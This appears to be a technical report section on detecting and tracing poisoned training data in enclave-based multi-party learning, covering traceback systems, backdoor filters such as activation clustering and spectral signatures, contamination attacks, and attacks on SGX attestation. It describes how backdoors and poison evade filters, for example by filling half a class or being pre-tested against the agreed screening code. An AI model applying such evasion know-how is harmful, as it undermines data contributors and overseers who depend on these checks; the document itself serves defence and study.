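A contributor who poisoned the training data has a reason to refuse to hand it over, or to say that a disk failed. But an honest hospital may also refuse, to protect its patients, and files get lost by accident. VGG-Face, for example, accumulated dead links within about three years.

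This makes it hard to decide how to interpret a missing file. If investigators treat it as a sign of guilt, they punish hospitals that lost data by accident or deleted it as the law required. If they ignore it, attackers will delete the evidence. The contributors could instead agree on a retention period in their contract. A hospital that couldn't produce a file during that period would be in breach, whatever the file contained, unless it could show a legal duty to delete it. After the period ended, investigators would draw no conclusion from a missing file.

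The operator could also keep the encrypted uploads, so contributors would only have to keep their keys. CalTrain uses one key for all of a contributor's examples, and handing it over would expose them all. A contributor could avoid this by deriving a separate key for each scan from a master key, then releasing only the keys that investigators need. Investigators would still have to check the hash, because a dishonest contributor can construct an AES-GCM ciphertext that decrypts to a different file under each of two keys.

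### Retention and erasure law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed retention period. Organisations may keep data that identifies people for only as long as their purpose requires, though they may keep it longer for scientific research under safeguards. A hospital could name investigating model errors as one of its purposes, but it would have to justify how long it keeps the scans for this.

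Patients can also demand erasure in some cases, such as when the hospital no longer needs the data, or when they withdraw their consent and the hospital has no other legal basis for using it. The hospital must normally pass the request on to anyone it gave the data to, which would include the training project. There are exceptions if another law requires the hospital to keep the data, if erasure would seriously impair scientific research, or if the hospital needs the data for a legal claim. The legal claim exception could protect evidence once a dispute begins, but it probably doesn't justify keeping every scan indefinitely in case one arises.

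American law is more favourable to traceback. The federal health-privacy rules (HIPAA) let patients see and correct their records but give them no general right to have them deleted, and many states require hospitals to keep medical records for years. But a hospital can meet these requirements without keeping the exact file it uploaded for training.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on a position for simplifying the European rules. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new article would expressly let developers use personal data for AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", without consent. The article isn't law yet, and the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own position until February 2027. Under the current GDPR, using health data also requires a specific exception, such as explicit consent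 or scientific research. People can object to processing based on legitimate interest, and a successful objection gives them a right to erasure.

### Tracing without disclosure

UTrace stores gradient sketches during training, so it can compute responsibility scores later without the original data. Rose and colleagues designed it this way partly because contributors may be unavailable when an error appears, or may have had to delete their data. CalTrain can also search its stored fingerprints without the originals, but once the images are gone, nobody can look at them to see whether a label was wrong.

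The sketches and fingerprints may also be subject to erasure. Under the GDPR, data remains personal if someone could reasonably link it to an individual using other information. A hospital that holds a patient's scan can use its hash to find the matching linkage record, so the record is probably personal data at least until the hospital deletes the scan. After that, the operator could argue that nobody can identify the patient, but anyone with another copy of the scan could still find the match. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. That position wouldn't exempt the sketches by narrowing the definition.

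Linkage records also make it easier to comply with erasure requests. *OriginBlame* points out that methods for making a model forget data require a list of the examples to remove, but most training pipelines lose track of who supplied what. In CalTrain, a hospital could submit the hashes of a patient's scans, and the operator could find and delete the matching records. Later searches would then no longer find those scans.

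Contributors who still have their data can allow an investigation without showing the data to anyone. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that runs audits under secure multi-party computation. Each contributor commits to its dataset before training. During an audit, it supplies the dataset again in secret-shared form and proves that the data is unchanged. If a contributor alters its data or stops the audit, Arc identifies that party to the servers running the audit. The contract can then penalise that party without anyone having to decide what the data contained.

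Recomputing a hash under multi-party computation is slow, so Arc treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial:

g(b) = x₁b + x₂b² + … + x_d b^d

The contributor commits to g before training. In the audit, the servers pick a random number β, compute g(β) from the secret-shared data, and check that the committed polynomial has the same value there. For example, the data (3, 5) gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26 at β = 2, while the altered data (3, 6) gives 30. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree on at most d values of β, and there are more than 10⁷⁵ possible values, so an altered dataset has practically no chance of passing. A random mask hides g(β), which would otherwise reveal something about the data. Lycklama and colleagues report that this method was up to 10,000 times faster than the others they tested.

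### Proving who supplied a scan

CalTrain's enclave accepts a scan if it has a valid AES-GCM authentication tag made with the contributor's key. The enclave checks a tag by recomputing it with the same key and comparing the results, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one. Within the enclave, a valid tag must still have come from hospital B's key, because only hospital B and the enclave have that key and the agreed code doesn't make up scans.

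A court has no such assurance. Hospital B can argue that somebody broke into the enclave, took the key, and used it to encrypt a poisoned scan. The tag would look the same. The source field in the linkage record can't rule this out, because the enclave wrote that too. Investigators would have to show that nobody had broken the hardware or forged its attestation.

A digital signature avoids this problem because it uses two keys. Hospital B signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who broke into the enclave would therefore be unable to sign scans in hospital B's name. Under European law, if an organisation uses a qualified electronic seal, a kind of signature for legal entities, courts presume that the data came from that organisation and that nobody has changed it.

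Hospital B can cover all its scans with one signature. It can hash every scan together with its label and a random salt, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remains. It signs this final hash, called the root of a Merkle tree, along with the project's name. To prove later that a particular scan was among 10,000, someone needs the scan, its label, its salt and 14 other hashes totaling 448 bytes, but doesn't need to reveal the other 9,999 scans.

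The signature shows what hospital B submitted, but not which model was trained on it. In Arc, contributors sign again after training. Each one receives a list of every contributor's commitment and a commitment to the finished model, checks that its own data is on the list, and signs the whole list. CalTrain could do the same with a list produced by the enclave, but contributors would still rely on the hardware to ensure that the list is correct.

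Signatures don't help hospital B if an intruder breaks into its network and uses its private key. A hospital could make this harder by keeping the key on a separate device and requiring two employees to approve each upload. Without such precautions, the signature could make a hacked hospital look guiltier, because the hospital can no longer argue that somebody else had the key.

### False accusations

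UTrace's target of accusing only 0.1% of honest contributors sounds strict, but the test runs once for every contributor and every error. With ten innocent contributors and 1,000 ordinary errors, the expected number of false accusations is

10 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10

If these accusations are independent, each hospital has a 63% chance of receiving at least one and a 26% chance of receiving two or more. In practice they would probably cluster. A hospital with unusual scans could receive most of the ten, which would look like repeated misconduct.

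If an eleventh hospital planted a backdoor that caused five further errors, UTrace would produce at most five correct accusations alongside about ten false ones. To reduce the expected number of false accusations from the ordinary errors to 0.1, the false-accusation rate would have to be 0.001%. That rate would be hard to verify, because investigators would need 100,000 scores from innocent contributors to expect even one false accusation. The stricter threshold would also miss more attackers.

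Investigators could instead filter out ordinary errors first. Shan and colleagues do this with the first step of Poison Forensics, which splits the training data into two clusters and unlearns each in turn. An ordinary error tends to depend on all the data, so unlearning either cluster changes the model's answer. If unlearning one cluster doesn't change the answer, the error may come from poison in the other. They tried this on 100 ordinary errors from each of five datasets and on 2,000 inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model, and the test mistook none of them for poisoning.

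The filter made no mistakes on 500 ordinary errors, but its true mistake rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, six of the 1,000 errors would pass the filter, and UTrace would make about 0.06 false accusations instead of ten. This assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, but both may misclassify the same error as poisoning.

Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm the result before any lasting decision, and they say nobody can assign blame without a reliable record of where the data came from. The consequences could also match the strength of the evidence. A single high score might justify asking hospital B to check its files, but excluding the hospital from the project should require evidence of fault.

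Contributors can also manipulate the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant in federated learning can raise its own measured contribution and shift those of honest participants without making the model less accurate. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang and Deng, 2024) describes similar inflation in central training. The attackers in both papers seek credit or payment, but Gao and colleagues warn that distorted scores could also lead a system to misidentify harmful participants.

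### One attacker with several names

An attacker who registers four clinics can divide the poison among them. Suppose a backdoor needs at least 200 poisoned scans and each clinic supplies 100. If investigators remove two clinics' data, 200 poisoned scans remain and the backdoor still works. By Chockler and Halpern's formula, each clinic's responsibility is 1/3, although the attacker who controls all four has a responsibility of 1.

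UTrace handles this better than unlearning does, but it identifies attackers by comparing contributors with one another and assumes that fewer than half of the datasets are malicious. If 10 real hospitals trained a model with 11 fake clinics, the clinics' high scores would be normal for the group.

Signatures can't stop one person from posing as several contributors, because that person can create any number of keys. Arc assumes that a trusted registry has already given each contributor an identity. This is easy for four cancer centres that know one another, but a marketplace that buys data from strangers would have to check who owns each company. Investigators could also look for contributors whose suspicious scans are nearly identical, but two honest hospitals that downloaded the same poisoned public dataset would match just as closely.

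### False complaints

A user could try to damage a hospital's reputation by reporting an error that never happened. In CalTrain, a false complaint could also expose patients' data, because the named contributors have to hand over their scans. The design doesn't require proof that the model made the reported prediction.

Arc audits a prediction only if the user presents a valid receipt for it. The user receives this receipt when the model makes the prediction. It contains commitments to the input and the answer, along with signatures that link them to the model and its training data. A user therefore can't get an audit of a prediction they never received, or forge a receipt to incriminate an honest contributor.

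But a user can still get a genuine receipt for a scan altered to incriminate hospital A. Shan and colleagues call this a "false flag" attack and argue that it is harder than causing an error, because the attacker also needs access to the training data. A rival hospital may already have some of that data, such as scans of patients who moved from hospital A.

The project could make this harder by requiring complainants to identify themselves and limiting how many complaints each can make. It could also ask for the original scan from the machine that took it, to check whether anyone altered it. These rules would discourage some honest complaints too, especially from patients, who may not be able to get the original file.

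### Naming contributors instead of examples

CalTrain shows investigators which examples are suspicious. To protect patients' privacy, UTrace identifies only the contributors, which also means that no one has to hand over a scan just because it resembles the misclassified one.

However, a hospital can't easily defend itself if it doesn't know which scans are under suspicion. If hospital B supplied 10,000 scans, it would have to check them all to find a clerk's mistake or signs of an intruder. The other contributors also learn too little to decide whether hospital B was at fault.

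An enclave could send the hashes of the highest-scoring scans to hospital B alone. The hospital already knows what it submitted, so this would reveal nothing about other hospitals' patients, although it might reveal something about the misclassified scan. Hospital B could then check its files and decide what to disclose. If it had planted the poison, it could also use the list to find and destroy the evidence, so the operator should have the signed hashes and encrypted copies before the enclave sends the list.

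## Screening contributions inside the enclave

Traceback begins only after somebody notices that the model has made a mistake. An enclave could look for bad data earlier, because its code can read every decrypted scan. Mo and colleagues describe filtering out bad records as an almost unavoidable step in preparing training data. A program that all the contributors have agreed on can do this without showing the scans to anyone. Chen and colleagues, who built Citadel++, assume that enclaves can check datasets this way.

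CalTrain checks that each scan came from a registered contributor, but not whether it looks poisoned. Two filters published in November 2018, a month before CalTrain, would fit into its second enclave, which already runs every training example through the trained network. Both filters need a trained network, so the contributors would have to train once, remove what the filter flags, and train again.

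### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a network can give two scans the same label for different reasons. It calls an ordinary scan "clear" because the tissue looks healthy. It calls a poisoned scan "clear" because it sees a tumour and a white square. This difference should appear in the activations, the numbers that the last hidden layer computes just before the class scores. The method has five steps:

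1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through it and keep the activations.
3. Take the examples of one class and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split the class into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that finds two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned, then move on to the next class.

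K-means finds two groups even in a clean class, so a split alone doesn't show poisoning. The quickest test is to compare the groups' sizes. In the 2018 experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable test is to retrain the network without one group and then use it to classify that group. If the new network classifies most of the removed "clear" scans as "tumour", somebody probably changed their labels.

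When 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw images sorted only 58.6% correctly. The method made no mistakes on road signs or film reviews.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also suggest that a person confirm the result by looking at a mosaic of the images in each group. An enclave can't release the mosaic without exposing patients' scans, so it would have to act on the numerical results alone.

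### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead. For each class, they find the direction v in which the examples' features vary most. The score is the squared distance from the class average along that direction:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) stands for the features of example i and R̄ for their average over the class. Suppose ten scans carry the label "clear". Along v, eight clean scans lie at 0 and two poisoned ones at 10, so the average is 2. The clean scans score 4 and the poisoned ones 64.

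The defender sets an upper limit on how many poisoned examples to expect, removes 1.5 times that number from each class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where μ_D and μ_W are the average features of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is a limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. With σ = 1 and 10% poison, the averages have to be at least 7.7 apart. With 1% poison, they have to be 24.5 apart, so a small amount of poison must stand out more for the guarantee to hold.

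In tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, and the filter usually removed all or nearly all of them. In one of the hardest cases it missed 57 of 250, but retraining still reduced the backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images.

The filter also removes examples from clean classes. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), which tested several backdoors planted at once, it discarded 15% of every class. It was the best existing defence overall on CIFAR-10 but failed on a traffic-sign dataset. In hospital data, scans of unusual but genuine tumours would probably be among the first removed, since they lie far from the average.

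### When poison fills half a class

Both filters assume that most of each class is clean. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested them on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, using a white square as the trigger. On the X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned, it found none, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered inputs. The spectral scores had an AUC of 0.545, little better than guessing.

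The size of the target class is probably the explanation. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so 5,000 poisoned images with one label make up half of that class. The X-rays have only two classes, and the same rate came to 28% of the target class. Tamang's version of clustering flags a group only if it contains at most 35% of the class, so it does not flag a group that contains half.

Tamang does not explain why the spectral scores failed, but the scoring formula suggests a possible reason. If five of the ten scans in the earlier example were poisoned, the average would be 5 and every scan, poisoned or clean, would score 25. The same problem may explain the results in *PSBD* (2024), where spectral signatures caught 43.9% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and flagged 45.6% of the clean ones. Six of the seven attacks in that test poisoned 10% of the dataset.

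A small hospital can't supply half the scans in a large class like "clear". But if a model has a separate class for a rare tumour with only 20 genuine scans, the hospital needs to add only 20 more to make up half of that class.

Clean data can also trigger the filters. In two of Tamang's five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, and in the other three it flagged none. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a hospital could lose scans because of randomness in training.

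### Newer attacks

*FLARE* (2024) compares activation clustering with a newer filter, also called FLARE, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The table gives percentages for five of the attacks:

| Attack | Clustering: poison found | Clustering: clean images flagged | FLARE: poison found | FLARE: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target class | 99.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
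| Faint overlay, one target class | 0.0 | 6.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean-label | 0.0 | 7.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Patch, each class relabelled as the next | 0.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Patch, random labels | 0.7 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Clustering caught the simple patch attack even though poisoned images made up about half of the target class, so poisoned and clean images can be separable even where Tamang's 35% limit hides them. But when the two groups are similar in size, picking the smaller one as the poison is close to guessing at random. That may be why clustering flagged only clean images in the overlay attack.

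The clean-label result is weaker evidence. Poisoning 10% of a balanced ten-class dataset without changing any labels apparently means altering every image in the target class, which leaves no clean ones for comparison.

In 2018, clustering scored 99.97% on handwritten digits against an attack that relabels each class as the next one. Against the same attack on CIFAR-10, it found 0.04% of the poisoned images. This attack, a permutation backdoor, depends on the object as well as the patch, so the poisoned images may no longer stand out in the network's last layers. FLARE therefore takes the most unusual value from every feature map in all the hidden layers. It then divides the examples into two groups and removes the one that holds together better as the clustering gets stricter. Across 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE found at least 80.5% of the poisoned images and flagged under 0.3% of the clean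 ones. CalTrain's second enclave could run FLARE too.

Clean-label poison can escape detection even when it is a small minority. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter could flag 135 images and was given the class to search, but for most pairs of classes it found no poison. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) reports that activation clustering failed similarly on sensor readings. Qi and colleagues' attacks, which avoid latent separability, also evaded both methods.

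Screening inside an enclave gives attackers an advantage, because contributors read and approve the screening code before they send any data. A dishonest contributor can test poisoned data against the same filter on its own machines and submit only what passes.

### Contamination attacks

A contributor can also do damage without a trigger. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, studied this in the kind of central training that enclaves make possible. Their example is a group of banks that train a model to judge mortgage applications. One bank alters its records to link a customer's race or gender with rejection. The other banks then turn away customers of that race or gender, and the dishonest bank can take them on.

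As a safeguard, the server in this design gives a party the joint model only if that model does better on the party's validation data than a model trained on the party's own records. A contributor who sends worthless data would therefore gain nothing. A contaminated model can still pass this test, because most of its training data is good and the planted link affects only some records.

Hayes and Ohrimenko divided each of three datasets among ten parties and contaminated 5% of the pooled records, which is half of what one party holds. They measured how often the model gave the planted label to records with the chosen attribute:

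| Dataset | Planted link | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | Black people and low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card | Single men and default | 11% | 23% |
| News20 (newsgroup posts) | The word "Computer" and the topic baseball | 0% | 37% |

The joint model was still more accurate than the local ones in every case, so the server would have released it.

Hayes and Ohrimenko tried several simple checks. Measuring precision separately for each label exposed the attack on the Adult dataset when 10% of the records were contaminated, but the signal was weaker at lower rates. They also trained the model without one party's data and tested it on that data. The results for the attacker and honest parties were almost the same when contamination was between 1% and 8% of the training set, and this check requires training a new model for each party.

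A statistical test comparing how often each attribute occurs in two parties' data did better. On Adult, it detected an attacker who had changed more than 5% of its own records, a tenth of the number used in the attack above. However, the test relies on honest parties having similar data, so it would flag a cancer centre and a screening clinic even if both were honest. The attacker could also evade the test by removing the attribute from other records to keep the totals unchanged.

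### Training that hides the contributor

Hayes and Ohrimenko's own defence changes the training instead of removing records. They add a second network, g, which sees only the output of the main model f and guesses which party supplied the record. The two networks compete. While g learns to guess better, f learns to increase

L_f − c · L_g

where L_f is the average log probability that f gives to the correct label, L_g is the average log probability that g gives to the correct party, and c sets the balance between them. Hayes and Ohrimenko used c = 3. If hospital B alone labels scans of patients over 80 "clear", a model that learns this rule will produce "clear" more often for hospital B's records. This helps g identify hospital B, so f has a reason to drop the rule. Nobody needs to know which attribute, label or party to look for.

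The defence substantially reduced the planted links on all three datasets. On Adult, the links fell close to the level found in a model trained only on an honest party's records, regardless of how many records the attacker had changed. Another version of the defence reduced the links even when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties.

Hayes and Ohrimenko also tested the defence on parties with different data, by dividing the Adult dataset among nine parties by occupation. Without the defence, a separate network correctly identified which party had supplied 64.2% of the training records. With the defence, this fell to 19.3%, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. Accuracy on the main task fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%.

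Hospitals might lose more accuracy than this. If 80% of a cancer centre's scans show tumours and only 2% of a screening clinic's do, a correct answer of "tumour" points to the cancer centre, so the model can't hide the source completely without making mistakes. Hayes and Ohrimenko acknowledge that a model may be unable to satisfy both goals, which is why they include the weight c.

The defence was not tested on backdoors, and it may work less well against them because the second network receives only the model's output. If a backdoored model confidently labels a tumour scan "clear" because the scan contains a white square, that output can look the same as the output for a healthy patient.

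#### The effect on traceback

CalTrain's fingerprints come from the class scores, and the defence trains the model to remove signs of the contributor from its output. The fingerprints of Hospital B's poisoned scans might therefore no longer lie close together or stand apart from those of other hospitals' scans. If the planted error survives in a weaker form, a nearest-neighbour search could have more trouble finding the scans that caused it. UTrace might be less affected, because its sketches also use the features that enter the last layer, which the defence changes only indirectly. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Hayes and Ohrimenko tested traceback on a model trained this way.

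The defence can't erase the contributor's name from the linkage record, because the enclave takes the name from the key that authenticated the scan, before the model processes the scan. The defence also needs the name, since the second network can learn to guess the contributor only if the training program has the correct answer. If the search finds the right scan, the record still identifies its contributor, however well the model hides who that is.

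### CrowdGuard

Screening is harder in federated learning because the server has no records to check, only the sites' models, which can themselves leak patients' data. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024) addresses this with enclaves on the server and at each hospital. Each hospital trains a model and sends it to the server's enclave, which passes all the models to the hospitals' enclaves. These test the models on local data and vote on which ones look poisoned. The server's enclave then removes the rejected models and averages the rest.

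The hospitals don't have scans with the attacker's trigger, so a poisoned model will usually give them correct answers. CrowdGuard therefore measures how far each model's hidden-layer outputs differ from those of the previous shared model, assuming that a backdoor changes some of these outputs even for ordinary scans. For each hospital, it divides this difference by the difference for the hospital's own model, subtracts one and squares the result. Suppose the hospital's own model differs from the shared one by 2 at some layer, another honest model by 2.2, and a poisoned one by 6. The results are 0.01 for the other honest model and 4 for the poisoned one.

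The hospital's enclave then runs statistical tests on these values. If they indicate poison, it splits the models into two groups, rejects the smaller one, and repeats the tests on the rest. Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard found every poisoned model and rejected no clean ones in a wide range of experiments, including some where the sites had very different data. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average with enclaves on ordinary processors.

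The enclaves keep the models secret, but a malicious hospital can still corrupt its vote by giving its own enclave false test data. To counter this, the server groups similar votes and discards the smaller group before it takes a majority. This works only if attackers control fewer than half of the hospitals. CrowdGuard also rejects a hospital's whole model, so the hospital doesn't learn which of its scans caused the problem.

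### What a record adds to screening

Screening can stop a backdoor before anyone uses the model, without requiring anyone to disclose a scan. Its false alarms also do less harm than those of traceback. A filter that wrongly removes 3% of an honest hospital's scans makes the model slightly worse, whereas a wrongful accusation may draw the hospital into a legal dispute. The contributors can therefore let the filter remove scans on weaker evidence than they would require to blame a hospital.

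Traceback may find poison that a filter missed, because the investigator starts with a misclassified scan that probably contains the trigger, while the filter has to search the whole dataset for an unknown trigger.

The linkage record also makes later cleanup easier. If investigators trace an error to three of hospital B's scans, the enclave can use the record to find everything else hospital B supplied, including scans in other classes, and screen it more strictly. The enclave could also log which scans the filter removed and who supplied them. If it sent hospital B a list of its removed scans, an honest hospital could correct its labels, but an attacker could use the list to improve its poison. It might be safer to withhold the list until the final model is ready.

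In 2017, Nathalie Baracaldo and colleagues proposed a filter that uses data provenance and judges data by its effect on the model's performance. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues rejected that approach for backdoors partly because the defender has no inputs with the trigger, so the model's performance looks normal. They also pointed out that the approach needs too much retraining for deep networks. A reported error can supply an input with the trigger, and traceback can narrow the search to a few contributors, so the enclave would have far fewer models to retrain.

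## What attestation proves and how the hardware has been broken

CalTrain's sixth claim is that the hardware and its attestation are secure. The other five claims depend on it, because contributors release their keys only after checking a report signed by the processor. Anyone who later relies on the linkage record also relies on that hardware.

### What the report signs

An SGX report contains a hash of the enclave's initial memory, a hash that identifies the program's developer, version numbers, a flag for debug mode, and a short field that the enclave can fill with its own data (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024, *Laminator*). Reports for confidential virtual machines are similar. In Intel's TDX, the field for custom data holds 64 bytes (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*).

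Contributors have to check every field in the attestation report. An enclave in debug mode produces a report with a valid signature and the expected measurement, but the operator can read its memory. An old version number means the machine lacks recent security fixes. The free field often holds a hash of the enclave's public key. Without this hash, an operator could show a hospital a genuine enclave's report while the hospital's encrypted connection went to a different program.

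The signature on a TDX report depends on a chain of keys:

1. The processor authenticates the measurements with a secret key that software can't read.
2. An Intel program called the quoting enclave checks the result and signs the report.
3. A second Intel enclave vouches for the quoting enclave's key, using a certification key specific to that chip.
4. A certificate from Intel vouches for the chip's certification key.

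Anyone who steals one chip's certification key can certify their own signing key and use it to sign any report they like.

### What the report leaves out

A valid report does not show whether the training data is good. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding certificates from outside bodies that have reviewed a dataset, but those reviewers would have to see the patients' scans. An enclave can instead sign statistics about the hidden data, such as each hospital's share of "tumour" labels. It could also sign a statement that the agreed screening filter ran.

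The report may also miss changes made after a virtual machine starts. AMD's SEV-SNP measures the machine only at launch, so the measurement stays the same if an engineer later logs in and edits the training script. Intel's TDX adds four runtime registers. When the virtual machine loads a new component, its software can update a register with

new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the component)

Nobody can undo an update to the registers, but they cover only what the software measures. Contributors can reduce this problem by agreeing on a system image that doesn't allow logins or unapproved programs.

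Some of the machine's startup data comes from the untrusted host. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by a developer of such systems, describes the BadAML attack, which uses hardware-description tables supplied by the host. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest operating system runs with access to private memory. TDX can measure the tables, but a measurement is useful only if contributors know what value to expect, and Google's cloud doesn't publish signed values for these tables.

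The attestation report shows that a genuine chip produced it, but not where the machine is. The chip could be in a guarded data centre or in the operator's basement.

### Linking a model to its data and code

Besides knowing which program started, contributors usually want evidence that a particular model came from a particular dataset. Laminator provides this by running a measuring program inside an SGX enclave. The program hashes the training data, settings and network design, trains the model, and hashes the trained model. It then puts a hash of these measurements in the attestation report's free field, so the processor's signature covers them.

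This added at most 0.32% to training time, for a tiny network that took 11 seconds to prepare and train. For a larger image network, it added 1.4 seconds to a run of nearly 11 hours. Training on only 11,852 small photographs took that long because SGX can't use a GPU.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to large models, using a TDX virtual machine and an H100 GPU. The attestation report covers the name of the operation, a random challenge that prevents anyone from reusing an old report, and hashes of all inputs and outputs. For GPU work, it also includes evidence from the GPU about its firmware and settings.

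Large datasets cause a problem because they may not fit in protected memory. If the virtual machine hashed a dataset on disk and then read it again for training, the operator could swap some records in between. PAL\*M instead hashes each record as training reads it. Training reads records in random order, so PAL\*M combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

H = ∏ᵢ h(dᵢ ‖ i) mod q

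where dᵢ is record i, h is a hash function and q is a large prime. Suppose q is 101 and three scans hash to 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which leaves 82 after division by 101. If the operator supplies scan 1 when the program asks for scan 3, the third hash might be 17 instead of 11. The product then leaves 90, and the mismatch exposes the swap. Including the position i also exposes an operator that exchanges two records, which would otherwise leave the product unchanged. The real q has 2,048 bits.

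The table shows how much PAL\*M increased running times, calculated from the published measurements. The comparison system already used TDX, so the figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself.

| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions | 2.6% | 12.6% |
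| Preparing text for training | 0.4% | 60% |
| Calculating statistics about a dataset | 0.02% | 74% |

Hashing a record from disk took about 2.4 milliseconds, regardless of the operation. This delay matters little for training GPT-2, which took 43 milliseconds per record, but it matters a lot for preparing text, which took four milliseconds per record. At the same speed, a 12-epoch run on 50,000 scans would need about 24 minutes of hashing. A dataset of small images like CIFAR-10 fits easily in protected memory, so the program could hash it once in a few seconds at most.

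PAL\*M can also sign individual predictions. These signatures could replace the receipts that Arc uses to stop people from reporting errors that never happened. Signing increased the time for one Llama 3.1 answer from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mainly because PAL\*M first hashes the whole model. The increase was 13% when spread over a conversation of 50 questions.

*Atlas* (2025) covers every step in producing a model, such as cleaning data, training and fine-tuning. Each step runs in a confidential virtual machine and adds a signed entry to a chain, which a separate service checks for users. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, Atlas leaves out the GPU, and because it hashes whole files, an operator could change a dataset on disk after it is checked but before it is used.

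Contributors inspect source code, but the processor measures the compiled program, so they also need evidence that one was built from the other. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a tool that compiles code inside a confidential virtual machine. The tool writes a document listing the source version, the libraries, the compiler and the hashes of the finished files, then puts the document's hash in the attestation report. As Arko and Asad point out, this proves where a program came from but not what its authors intended, so a backdoor in the source code would still pass the check.

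### Binding the linkage record to the model

The same technique could fill a gap in CalTrain, where nothing shows that the fingerprinting enclave received the same files as the training enclave. Let h_D be a hash of the complete dataset, h_M a hash of the finished model, and h_Ω the root of a Merkle tree over all the linkage records. The two enclaves would each sign a statement:

- **Training enclave:** this code turned dataset h_D into model h_M.
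- **Fingerprinting enclave:** this code turned dataset h_D and model h_M into record h_Ω.

A hospital would check that both statements contain the same h_D and h_M, and that h_M matches the model it received. When a search later returned a suspicious record, the database would also supply the few hashes needed to connect that record to h_Ω. An operator that had replaced hospital A's name with hospital B's couldn't supply hashes connecting the altered record to h_Ω.

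If h_D is a hash of the contributors' individual lists, every hospital can check that its list was included. Deleting a patient's record later would change h_Ω, so an enclave would have to sign a new root along with an explanation of the deletion.

These statements hold only if the whole network runs in protected hardware. With CalTrain's original split, the enclave can't attest to the layers that the operator runs outside it.

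### Attacks through software

Gu and colleagues expected Intel's updates to have closed known holes, including those used by Foreshadow and SgxPectre, two side-channel attacks from 2018. Both attacks exploited the way processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but it may already have worked with secret data and left traces in its caches that other software can detect.

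An attacker needed control of the host's software, which CalTrain's operator has, but not physical access. Researchers used both attacks to extract attestation keys as well as enclave data, so the linkage record has been under threat for as long as CalTrain has existed.

Intel issued updates for both. After an update, a machine's reports show a new version number, so contributors can reject machines that haven't installed it. This makes software attacks easier to recover from, though data that has already leaked stays exposed. Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* that Intel never promised to stop side channels in SGX, and that some hardware attacks on the first version of SGX cannot be patched.

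Other software attacks change protected data instead of reading it. In 2023, CacheWarp let a malicious hypervisor undo some of the changes an AMD confidential virtual machine had made to its own memory.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small device placed between a server's memory module and its motherboard. The table compares them with the attacks from 2018:

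| Attack | Access needed | What researchers obtained | Hardware affected | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Control of the host's software | Enclave data and attestation keys | Intel SGX | Updates |
| SgxPectre | Control of the host's software | Enclave data and attestation keys | Intel SGX | Updates |
| WireTap | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | An attestation key | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
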